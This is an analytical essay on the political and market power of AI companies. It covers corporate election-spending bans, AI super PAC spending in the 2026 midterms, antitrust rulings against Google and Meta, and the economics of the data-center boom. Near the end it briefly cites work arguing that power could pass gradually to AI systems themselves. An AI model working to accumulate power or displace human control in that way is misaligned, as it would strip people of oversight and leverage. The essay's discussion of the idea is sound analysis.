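Some states have gone back to Rehnquist's point that a corporation gets its powers from the state. Hawaii's governor signed the first law based on it in May 2026. From July 2027, under the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), a corporation "shall not have the power" to spend money on elections or ballot measures.

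The Hawaii law also applies to companies chartered in other states, to avoid the problem that defeated Ohio in the 1890s, when Standard Oil moved its charter to New Jersey. If a court blocks that provision, the whole law lapses, presumably so that Hawaii does not restrict its own companies while out-of-state companies spend freely.

Montana voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, by 65 to 34 percent in November. Under the measure, a company that breaks the ban loses privileges such as limited liability, according to Holtzman Vogel's *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending*. The state Republican Party and several nonprofit groups sued 18 minutes before the Associated Press declared the result, according to Mabie (2026) in *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*. The party objects that it relies on corporate money for its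 independent spending. Ambarian (2026) reports in *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court* that Montana's attorney general will not defend the measure.

Tom Moore, whose paper for the Center for American Progress helped inspire both laws, argues that no court has ever said a state must give companies the power to spend money on politics. This is probably true, but *Citizens United* comes close to contradicting it. Kennedy quoted with approval an earlier opinion in which Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state cannot make companies give up free speech in exchange for corporate privileges. Montana's measure seems to do just that. It makes the "absence of political spending power" a condition of those privileges, according to wording quoted in Akintola's *Lawsuit Challenges Montana's New Ban on Corporate, Union, and Nonprofit Spending*. Moore's side has to persuade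 judges that never granting a power differs from taking away a right, and the current Supreme Court seems unlikely to agree.

Similar bills failed in 13 of the 14 states that introduced them in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Political Dark Money Limits Clear Hurdles in Hawaii, Montana*. Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026) records that by mid-November a federal judge had heard arguments over Hawaii's law but had not ruled.

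Even if both laws survive, they don't restrict spending by individuals. Elon Musk could still spend his own money in Montana, although his companies could not, according to UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending*. Michigan's Proposal 2, which passed with 81 percent of the vote, goes further in one respect. It bars political contributions by regulated utilities, major state contractors and the executives of both. Two utilities have sued over this ban. On 2 December a judge temporarily blocked another part of the measure, according to Michigan Public's *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan ‘money out of politics’ law* (2026). That part would require groups to disclose their finances if they run advertisements that mention candidates without openly supporting or opposing them.

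### Whose money was it in 2026?

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI money played a large part. Two networks of super PACs spent most of it. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stricter safeguards.

Most of the large gifts that reporters have traced came from people, not companies. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, also gave $25 million. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First but barred it from spending the money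 on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Some company money may be hidden, because Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that does not have to name its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) repeats a report that the AI company Perplexity gave the network $100,000. But the AI networks still look different from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which they took as a model. *The rise of the pro-AI PAC* (Marketplace, 2025) cites a Public Citizen finding that crypto companies and their super PACs provided nearly half of all corporate money in the 2024 election.

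The Tillman Act never covered executives' own money, so it would not have stopped Andreessen, Horowitz or Brockman from giving, and neither would a new ban on corporate spending. Their gifts were legal because *Buckley* freed individuals to spend independently and *SpeechNow* let them pool unlimited sums in one committee.

### Safe winners and contested races

NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates (85 percent) won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own figures, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59 percent) won.

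The comparison is misleading because Leading the Future supported many candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake's record shows how much such candidates can inflate a win rate. Its spokesman claimed winners in 86 of 93 races, but Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

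A donor may have good reasons to back a safe winner, who will still be in Congress in January and may remember the help, but the victory is not evidence that the money affected the result. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future preferred primaries, where advertising could have more effect because fewer people vote and candidates are less well known, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

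The most expensive of these primaries was for a Democratic seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI companies. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June. The industry's money may have beaten him, but more AI money was spent for him than against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation in Bores's place.

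The victory also cost the network money. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

The largest late gamble was on the Senate race in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican incumbent. They spent much of it after Sledge had made his count. Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

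Musk, who controls his own AI company, spent more than $445 million, several times as much as both AI networks combined. Estimates of how much of it went to Texas range from $205 million to $224 million, and Republicans lost nearly every statewide race there. But Musk was supporting a party in general, so we can learn little about AI policy from his spending.

These losses do not show that the money backfired. The president's party usually loses midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. In Ohio, crypto groups spent about $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, according to Lang (2024), in *US congressional races where crypto is hoping for big payoffs*. They spent $64 million to keep him from returning in 2026, but he won. The national mood had changed a great deal in those two years, and that change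 probably mattered more than the extra $24 million.

### Between elections

AI money was on both sides in 2026, whereas Hanna collected from businesses that mostly wanted the same thing. Each network could answer the other's advertisements in New York. But a super PAC can also influence legislators who never face its advertisements. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, believes Leading the Future wanted to frighten members of Congress away from regulating AI at all. She may be right, but if a legislator quietly drops a bill because he fears a primary challenge, there is no expenditure to report.

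Crypto again offers the best evidence. *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Eleanor Mueller, Semafor, 2025) reports that several candidates Fairshake helped elect in 2024 joined the committees that drafted a 2025 law on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. This does not prove that they wrote the law to please their donors, since Fairshake had chosen candidates who already shared its views. Nor does support guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

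Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Opponents therefore need only 41 of the 100 senators to block most bills, and they can try to influence those senators long after the campaign advertisements stop. Balles and colleagues found that donors do best in the House when the public is distracted. The industry spent its money in 2026 under nearly the opposite conditions, because AI was a prominent issue in the campaign.

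## Can antitrust still check dominant technology firms?

Forty-one senators can block a new AI law, but they can't repeal the Sherman Act, which already makes it illegal to monopolize a market. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil under that law in 1911. Since 2020 the federal government has pursued two monopoly cases against Google and one against Meta, the owner of Facebook. It proved that Google had broken the law in both Google cases but lost the case against Meta. No judge has ordered either company to sell a business.

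### Consumer welfare

Judges once read the antitrust laws as protecting small businesses and dispersing power, as well as keeping prices down. Robert Bork argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that the laws should protect only the welfare of consumers. A year later the Supreme Court cited him when it called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription". Under this standard, a judge asks whether a company's conduct has left buyers with higher prices, worse products or less innovation. The company's influence over a legislature doesn't count, so an antitrust case cannot directly address the kind of political harm the railroads did.

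To win a monopoly case, the government must first prove monopoly power. According to the D.C. Circuit's *U.S. v. Microsoft Corp.* (2001), a court can infer that power from a dominant share of a market that entry barriers protect. The government must also prove that the company gained or kept its power by shutting rivals out. A monopoly that comes from a better product, good management or luck is legal.

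### The Microsoft test

In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, whose Windows system ran most personal computers. Developers wrote programs for Windows because it had the most users, and people bought it because it had the most programs. Netscape's browser and the Java programming language threatened Windows' dominance because programs written for them could also run on other systems. Microsoft closed off many of the channels that Netscape and Java could have used to reach users.

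In June 2000 the trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. He had not held a hearing on the remedy. A year later the D.C. Circuit appeals court unanimously agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly but cancelled the breakup.

The appeals judges made liability fairly easy to prove. The government only had to show that Microsoft's conduct "reasonably appears capable of making a significant contribution" to keeping its monopoly. Nobody could know how Netscape would have developed if Microsoft had left it alone, and a rule that demanded that proof would encourage monopolists to attack rivals early. But a breakup required "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly.

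The government, by then under George W. Bush, gave up on a breakup and settled in November 2001. The settlement required Microsoft to let computer makers promote rival programs and to disclose technical information that rivals needed to make their products work with Windows.

The stricter test is hardest to meet when a company has excluded its rivals for a long time. Rivals that cannot reach customers for ten years also miss the income and experience they need to improve. By the time of the trial, the monopolist's product may be the best, and its lawyers can cite that quality as a lawful reason for its success, as Google's did.

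### Google's payments for default placement

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over its search engine on 20 October 2020, and 38 more states and territories sued about two months later. Many people use whatever search engine their phone or browser comes with, so Google paid Apple, the browser maker Mozilla, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Android phone makers that wanted Google's app store also had to install Google Search and Google's browser, Chrome.

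Standard Oil received money from the railroads that carried its oil, while Google paid the companies that distributed its search engine. But in both cases, the payments gave the railroads and distributors a financial reason not to treat rivals equally.

Judge Amit Mehta tried the case in the autumn of 2023 and ruled against Google on 5 August 2024. About half of American searches went through defaults that the contracts covered. Google therefore collected far more data than its rivals about what people searched for and which results they clicked. The data improved its results, which brought in more users and advertising, and the income helped pay for the next round of defaults. Google's share of American searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020. Searchers paid nothing, but Mehta found that Google could raise advertising prices without worrying about competitors, and that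 the contracts had discouraged other companies from investing in search.

### What the government asked for in search

Mehta held a second trial, on the remedy, in the spring of 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued his 230-page decision, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), on 2 September.

| The government's request | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|
| An end to exclusive contracts | Yes, and a default deal may last only one year |
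| Immediate sale of Chrome | No |
| Possible sale of Android after five years | No |
| Ban on payments for placement | No, but he may reconsider |
| Search data for competitors | Yes, but less than the government wanted, and no advertising data |
| Google's search results for competitors, at cost, for ten years | Yes, but at commercial prices and for five years |
| Advance notice of certain investments and acquisitions | No |
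| A judgment lasting up to ten years | Six years |

Mehta applied the Microsoft test to the proposed sale of Chrome and found that the government had not met it. Google's contracts had helped maintain its monopoly, but so had its better search results, investment and brand. He conceded that the contracts had contributed to these advantages by bringing Google more data, but he still could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to them. Google had built Chrome itself, and more than 80 percent of Chrome's users lived outside the United States, the only market in the case. The government's own economist expected a sale to move only about 7 percent of the market to rivals.

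The same economist thought a ban on payments could move 31 percent. Mehta considered this figure too speculative, but he agreed that the payments made the market very resistant to change. He worried about how a ban would affect the companies that received them. Apple would probably keep Google as its default because, as its executive Eddy Cue testified, Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers. Google would then save billions of dollars a year and lose few searches. Mozilla feared that its Firefox browser might go out of business without Google's money, and Samsung warned of more expensive phones. Concern for consumers, which had helped the government win the case, also helped Google keep making the payments.

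### How generative AI changed the remedy

No witness at the 2023 trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. In 2025, Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead.

Mehta responded by including AI in the remedy. Google may not make exclusive deals for its Gemini app, and companies such as OpenAI can qualify for its search data. But the rise of AI also made him more cautious. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that might take searches from Google, so he thought it better to let the market work before trying a payment ban. The evidence for this hope was mixed even then, since Google's American searches increased by 1.5 to 2 percent after it began to put AI summaries above its results.

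Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that antitrust enforcers want the D.C. Circuit to uphold the finding of monopoly but reverse the ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the court will hear the case in January 2027.

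The two sides disagree about whether AI companies should get Google's search results. Mehta ordered Google to supply results because a new search engine can learn to answer about 80 percent of queries fairly quickly, but the rest are so rare that only Google has seen enough of them. In the first year a competitor may use Google's results for no more than 40 percent of its queries, so it still has to build its own index. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the technical committee that helps to oversee the order told Mehta that Google could supply results to AI companies while blocking "grounding". Grounding means giving search results to an AI model so that it can base its answer on them. If the final terms forbid it, an AI company could presumably show Google's links beside a chatbot's answer but not use them to write the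 answer, which most chatbot makers would find much less useful.

### The advertising exchange

The second Google case concerned advertisements on other companies' websites. When someone opens a news page, software called an ad server offers the empty space on it to exchanges, where advertisers bid in a fraction of a second. Google owned the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products together. To get live bids from AdX, and so reach Google's huge pool of advertisers, a publisher in effect had to use DFP.

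The Justice Department (2025) argued that only a sale would reach "the root of the evil", one company's control of both products and Google's tool for buying advertisements. In September 2026, Brinkema rejected a sale, writing that structural remedies were "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in the National Law Review).

The National Law Review explains her reasons more fully. Lawful factors, including purchases that regulators had approved, had contributed greatly to Google's position, so the government failed the Microsoft test. The government had also not found a definite buyer for AdX, which depends on Google systems containing more than 100 million lines of code. Other companies had taken five to eight years to move software on that scale, while Google could implement new rules of conduct within 15 months. According to Digiday, Brinkema had also noted at closing argument that such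 rules could take effect during an appeal and a sale probably could not.

Her order forbids Google to tie AdX to DFP and requires it to make AdX bids available to competing ad servers on equal terms. Google must also drop several rules that favored AdX, including one that stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. The government's expert estimated that dropping this rule alone would reduce AdX's fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent. A monitor can inspect Google's source code. The order applies worldwide for six years, although the government had asked for fifteen.

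Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, thinks the order changes little. She writes that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another when customers complained, and that Brinkema gave this evidence too little weight. As for the missing buyer, interested companies had testified but could not commit to a purchase before examining the business. Brinkema answered that distrust alone cannot justify a breakup, since Google faces contempt penalties and private lawsuits if it disobeys.

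The practical objection to a sale is stronger than it was for the older monopolies. Standard Oil's refineries and Bell's local telephone companies already belonged to separate corporations, so the courts could split them off mostly by redistributing shares. AdX and Chrome share computers and software with Google's other products. But if judges avoid breakups for this reason, a company can protect itself by integrating its products more closely.

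### FTC v. Meta

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let both purchases go ahead. In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo them, arguing that Facebook had bought the two apps to remove threats to its monopoly.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, he held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, regardless of whether it had one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left only Snapchat and a small app called MeWe as competitors. Boasberg decided that Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube. He wrote that the line between social networking and other social media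 might once have made sense but "has since broken down".

The FTC's appeal will also be heard in January 2027. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Judge Boasberg’s Meta Decision Highlights a Judiciary Unwilling to Enforce the Law* blames the loss largely on his decision to count TikTok and YouTube as Meta's competitors. Boasberg had good reason to count them if people now use all these apps in much the same way. But his ruling makes it risky for the FTC to wait for evidence before challenging an acquisition. In 2012, the FTC could only have guessed whether Instagram would become a serious rival to Facebook, and by the time it had better evidence, the market had changed. The Clayton Act allows the FTC to sue earlier, but officials would have to be willing to act on a guess.

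### Should a monopolist keep what it gained?

Supporters of these decisions think the courts are doing their job. *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (Melamed, 2025) praises Mehta for matching the remedy to the violation and agrees with his decision not to order a breakup. MLex reports that critics see Google as a company that broke the law for years and remains an entrenched monopolist.

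The supporters are persuasive about Chrome. Google did not acquire it illegally, and the government itself estimated that a sale would have left the search monopoly largely in place. The critics have a better case on the payments, because Mehta found that the payments had frozen the market and then let them continue. The critics also have a better case on advertising technology, where Google got its main products by buying other companies. Brinkema found that Google had illegally acquired its monopolies there as well as maintained them. She admitted that this made a breakup "arguably closer", but still refused to order one.

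The decisions impose real obligations. AT&T's 1956 decree did too, but the patents it made free mainly helped companies that did not need AT&T's lines to reach customers. Google's competitors will get some of its data, but they still have to outbid it for a place on phones. If the AT&T precedent holds, the data will probably help AI companies that have their own popular apps more than it helps traditional search engines.

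### Is any AI developer a monopolist?

Mehta found in 2025 that generative AI was "highly competitive". Much of his evidence came from Google's employees and expert, who had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT agreed. New models from xAI and DeepSeek had reached the top ten within months, and no developer kept a clear lead in quality for long.

The same opinion contains a very different number. OpenAI calculated that in December 2024 it had about 85 percent of the American market, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. Google's estimate of daily queries in March 2025 was less lopsided:

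| Chatbot | Daily queries (millions) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,200 |
| Meta AI | More than 200 |
| Gemini | 140 |
| Grok | 75 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Perplexity | 30 |

ChatGPT had about 70 percent of the queries in this list, which leaves out Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

A share of 70 or 85 percent would usually count as dominant, but a court would also ask how easily rivals can enter. The witnesses pointed out that capital was plentiful. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, which shows that investors were willing to fund AI but also suggests how much a newcomer might need. Market definition matters just as much. OpenAI looks dominant in a market for chatbots, but Google is much larger if the market includes search engines, and the shares would differ again in a market for models that other businesses build into their products. As the Meta case shows, the government would need to prove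 a monopoly that still exists at the time of trial. Even a developer with a clear monopoly would break no federal law if it had won that monopoly simply by making the best model.

State law could set a different standard. California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act of 1907, covers agreements between companies but not a single company acting alone. In 2022 the legislature asked the California Law Revision Commission to study whether the state should also prohibit single-firm monopolization. Such a prohibition would matter for AI because several leading developers are based in California. The D.C. Circuit's test binds only federal courts in Washington, although other judges often follow it, so state judges applying a state monopolization law can decide how much proof a breakup requires.

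### When rivals cooperate on safety

Antitrust law can also discourage agreements that would serve the public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that competition pushes AI developers to neglect safety and that fear of antitrust suits may stop them from cooperating to prevent this. In 2024 Anthropic asked the government for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows, but that same year the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on how competitors may work together.

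The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do. They can test each other's models or share accident reports without limiting what anyone sells, although they would need to leave out prices and product plans. Fear of antitrust law has not prevented all cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed that year to share some safety information.

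An agreement to pause development when a model passes some danger threshold is much riskier. It would delay products that customers want, and courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself. Customers who believed that developers had coordinated a slowdown could sue for three times their losses. Public safety is not a reliable defence either. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that it could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A developer could still lawfully pause on its own, but it would risk losing customers to competitors that kept going.

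Felstead proposes official guidance and new legislation, modelled on existing laws that protect joint research. One of these, from 1984, makes courts weigh the benefits of a joint research project against its harm to competition. It also limits companies to paying actual damages if they register the project.

An exemption for AI safety would need tighter limits than that. The largest developers could agree on tests that small companies could not afford, or use a pause to protect the products they already sell. Theodore Vail also argued that limiting telephone competition served the public, and the limits protected AT&T for decades. Congress could reduce this danger by protecting the exchange of safety information in general but requiring any joint pause to have a public agency's approval and a fixed end date.

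## How do frontier AI companies differ from the trusts?

Even the AI developer with the most chatbot users has a weaker hold on them than Standard Oil had on its rivals in the 1880s. Independent refiners needed Standard's pipelines, whereas someone who dislikes ChatGPT can open a competitor's app within a minute. But AI companies have some advantages that no railroad or refiner had, and some of their apparent weaknesses protect the largest companies.

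### Rivals, open models and China

Standard Oil and its allies gained control of nearly all American refining in under ten years. No AI developer has gained a comparable technical lead, and Judge Mehta found in the Google search case that none had kept a clear lead for long. The changing lead weakens every developer's position, because businesses that built their software around one company's model can often switch to another's.

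Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose numerical settings anyone can download and run. These have usually trailed the best closed models by months rather than years, which limits what a closed developer can charge for all but its newest models. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, considers open models the main counterweight to the big AI companies, but thinks they need help, such as public access to computing power. Open models are a fragile protection because a company that publishes one model can keep the next one closed.

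Foreign competition has a more mixed effect, because it weakens American AI developers in the market but gives them a good argument in Washington. Russian oil pushed down Standard's margins after 1889, and cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek's could do the same to American AI prices. But AI companies can also claim that regulating them would endanger the country, which Standard could hardly do. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race with China has helped the companies avoid scrutiny. In 2024 a congressional commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI its top recommendation.

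### Who owns the computers?

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on other companies for chips, data centers and much of their money. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. According to a March draft of the paper, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a public credit rating, so they could not finance such projects alone. They rent capacity from cloud companies that can borrow cheaply. Kshirsagar goes further and describes OpenAI as a subordinate partner to Microsoft, and Anthropic as one to Amazon.

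In the 1870s Standard depended on the railroads in a similar way, until it built its own pipelines. Few AI developers could afford to build the equivalent. This dependence makes OpenAI and Anthropic weaker than their fame suggests, but it strengthens the cloud companies, which earn rent from several developers at once. Google is the closest match to Standard, because it develops frontier models, designs chips and owns its data centers.

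The cloud companies in turn depend on investors. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent about $97 billion on equipment and buildings in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would for the first time be more cash than their operations bring in. A loss of confidence among lenders would hurt them, as it hurt the Central Pacific in 1878. But Collis Huntington responded to nervous lenders by lobbying Congress harder, so dependence on borrowed money can also give a company more reason to seek political influence.

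Kshirsagar puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, while track laid in the 1880s was still earning money in the 1920s. His range may be too short, since cloud companies have generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years. Either way, a developer that stops investing soon falls behind, which makes each company's position less secure than a railroad's. But the short life of chips also makes a crash less useful to newcomers. Bankrupt railroads kept running, and in the 2000s internet companies built their businesses on fibre-optic cable whose original owners had gone bankrupt. A data center full of outdated chips offers a newcomer much less. Kshirsagar expects the survivors of an AI crash to be the companies with enough cash to keep buying new chips.

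### What can an AI company learn from its customers?

Kshirsagar also explains why past infrastructure booms benefited the public even when investors lost money. He gives three reasons why railroads could not keep most of the gains they made possible. They charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who grew a better crop kept the extra profit. They could not see which farms were doing well, and they could not easily take up farming themselves.

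Kshirsagar thinks none of these limits apply to AI companies. No regulator caps their prices, and a customer's bill rises as the customer's own product becomes popular. AI companies can also see which uses of their models are growing and launch competing products, as Microsoft and Google already do in office software. A company that rented Amazon's servers ten years ago still wrote its own program, but many AI products leave the reasoning to the supplier's model, which he calls "renting cognition".

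Kshirsagar draws the contrast too sharply, because railroads exceeded these limits whenever they could. They charged more where shippers had no alternative, and they agreed to report rival refiners' shipments to the South Improvement Company. Some owned the coal mines they served. Laws eventually restrained them, such as the Hepburn Act, which controlled rates and banned railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Kshirsagar notes that such limits did not take effect until nearly two decades after 1887. So AI companies resemble the railroads of the 1870s more closely than his comparison implies, though software makes it far easier to watch customers and copy their ideas.

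### Growth, reach and political work

ChatGPT gained more than 900 million weekly users in less than four years, according to The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* OpenAI still makes no profit, whereas Ford was earning about $1 billion a year in today's money ten years after its founding. Rapid growth is a political advantage because a company can become important to voters and officials before legislators decide how to respond. It is less of an advantage in the market while the company needs new investment to survive.

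An AI model is also useful in nearly every industry, from entertainment to defence, whereas kerosene was used mainly for lamps. The railroads served a similarly wide range of customers, which gave them power but also made them enemies, since merchants, farmers and oil producers all wanted lower rates. An AI company that overcharged or favoured certain customers could face an equally broad alliance that includes other large companies.

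An AI company whose own product drafts legal briefs, amendments and letters to legislators could get far more of this work for its money than a railroad, which had to pay lawyers to do it. The company's opponents could buy similar tools, though, and might gain more from them, just as a farmer who challenged a freight rate in court needed a cheap lawyer much more than the railroad did.

The two sides are less equal when the company controls the system that everybody else consults. Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, compares this control to a railroad's power to make land valuable or worthless by choosing where to put a station. He warns that as people come to rely on AI for information, the companies will be tempted to bias its answers towards their political and business partners, though he gives no example of a company doing so. Such bias would be harder to notice than a railroad's route, which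 anyone could see on a map.

Governments are also starting to rely on these companies. The American military already uses their AI tools, The Economist notes. The Defense Department's reliance on Bell Labs helped AT&T get the 1949 antitrust suit suspended, and an AI company that supplied the military could hope for similar help. The government could refuse such help more easily if it had several suppliers.

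Officials also care about the economy. A president who believes that the AI boom is holding it up may be reluctant to regulate the industry, even if he overestimates the effect. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all of the growth in American output in the last quarter of 2025. Matthew Klein's *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (2026) argues that the boost is much smaller than it looks, partly because imported chips count as investment but not as American production.

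### Ranking the tycoons

The Economist tried to measure how AI's leaders compare with earlier magnates. For each of 11 waves of technology in America over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet, it picked the five people most responsible for controlling and spreading the technology. It scored them on their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, on their personal wealth, and on a subjective estimate of how firmly they controlled their companies. It adjusted these figures for the size of the economy or population at the time.

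Henry Ford ranked first. John D. Rockefeller was richer at his peak, with a fortune equal to about 1.5 percent of GDP, but Ford employed about 0.15 percent of all Americans in 1925 and his family owned the whole company. Jeff Bezos ranked fourth, Elon Musk eighth and Mark Zuckerberg eleventh, mostly because of businesses other than AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google all ranked in the bottom half, because their organizations employ few people and none of them controls his company as Ford did. OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis reports to a superior at Google.

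The ranking is a useful correction to the idea that these men already far surpass Rockefeller. But it compares the early tycoons at their peak with living men whose industry is young, and The Economist admits that its data on the early tycoons are poor. It also doesn't score political influence directly, so Huntington's success in arranging a Senate committee would not count. Finally, it ranks people, while entrenchment can outlast them. The Bell monopoly lasted for 64 years after Theodore Vail died in 1920.

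Paul Krugman compared the wealth of the 5 richest Americans in 1918 with that of the 15 richest in 2025, using a larger group for 2025 because the population had more than tripled. He found that the modern group's wealth was larger as a share of both total wealth and GDP. He also cites a *New York Times* finding that 300 billionaires provided 19 percent of political contributions in 2024.

Krugman starts in 1918 because *Forbes* published its first list of top fortunes then. That was seven years after the breakup of Standard Oil, so his comparison can't show how concentrated wealth was in the 1880s. More importantly, he counts everyone's fortune, whatever its source, and much of Musk's comes from cars and rockets. His figures are good evidence that very rich people have more to spend on politics than their predecessors had, but they are little help in judging whether an AI company can keep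 out competitors.

### Railroads and data centers as shares of GDP

The most widely quoted comparison is between spending on data centers and spending on railroads. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gave these averages:

| Investment boom | Years | Share of GDP per year (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4 |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1 |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6 |
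| Telecommunications and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8 |
| AI data centers (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8 |

By September, he had raised the AI figure to 3.63 percent, or $10.3 trillion in total. Prospect gives the paper's later railroad figure as 2.24 percent for 1870 to 1890. The gap between AI and railroads had grown in six months from 0.4 percentage points to about 1.4, mainly because he now expected more construction.

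The railroad number measures actual spending, while most of the AI number is a forecast. Van Nieuwerburgh based the forecast on announced projects, assuming that only about 55 percent of them would be finished. One check on it is Klein's calculation that the five big cloud companies invested about $150 billion in the first quarter of 2026, equal to about 2 percent of American GDP. This is close to the railroads' average, but it includes spending abroad and on things other than AI. The research group Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by estimating American investment from official statistics on construction and computer purchases.

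The comparison also counts spending on short-lived chips the same as spending on track. About two thirds of the cost of an AI training campus goes on computing equipment and one third on buildings and power. If the whole buildout divides the same way, spending on the longer-lived buildings and power would come to only about 1.2 percent of GDP a year, well below spending on the railroads. We also can't tell from total spending who will end up with power. Several rivals building at once may be a sign of healthy competition, or of a crash to come. After the panic of 1873, railroads began to merge, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track.

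Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that AI would have to bring in $3.5 trillion in 2032, or 8.8 percent of GDP, for the investment to pay off. That is roughly the share Americans spend on food. Zuckerman thinks AI revenue can reach that level only if companies spend on AI much of what they now spend on workers. Krugman, quoted in IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026), also expects the boom to reduce demand for labour, because data centers employ few people.

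### If companies no longer need people

The anthracite miners won a raise in 1902 because the owners could not replace them. Two works from 2025 argue that AI could remove this kind of leverage from almost everyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry most that power will pass to AI systems themselves, without any sudden takeover. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, worry more about the governments and companies that own the systems. Their shared argument needs these premises:

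1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI will be able to do nearly all of people's work more cheaply, so displaced workers will not find enough new jobs, as they did after earlier inventions.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use AI even if their leaders would rather keep people.
4. Income will then go to the owners of AI, chips, land and energy, and governments will raise most of their revenue from a few companies.
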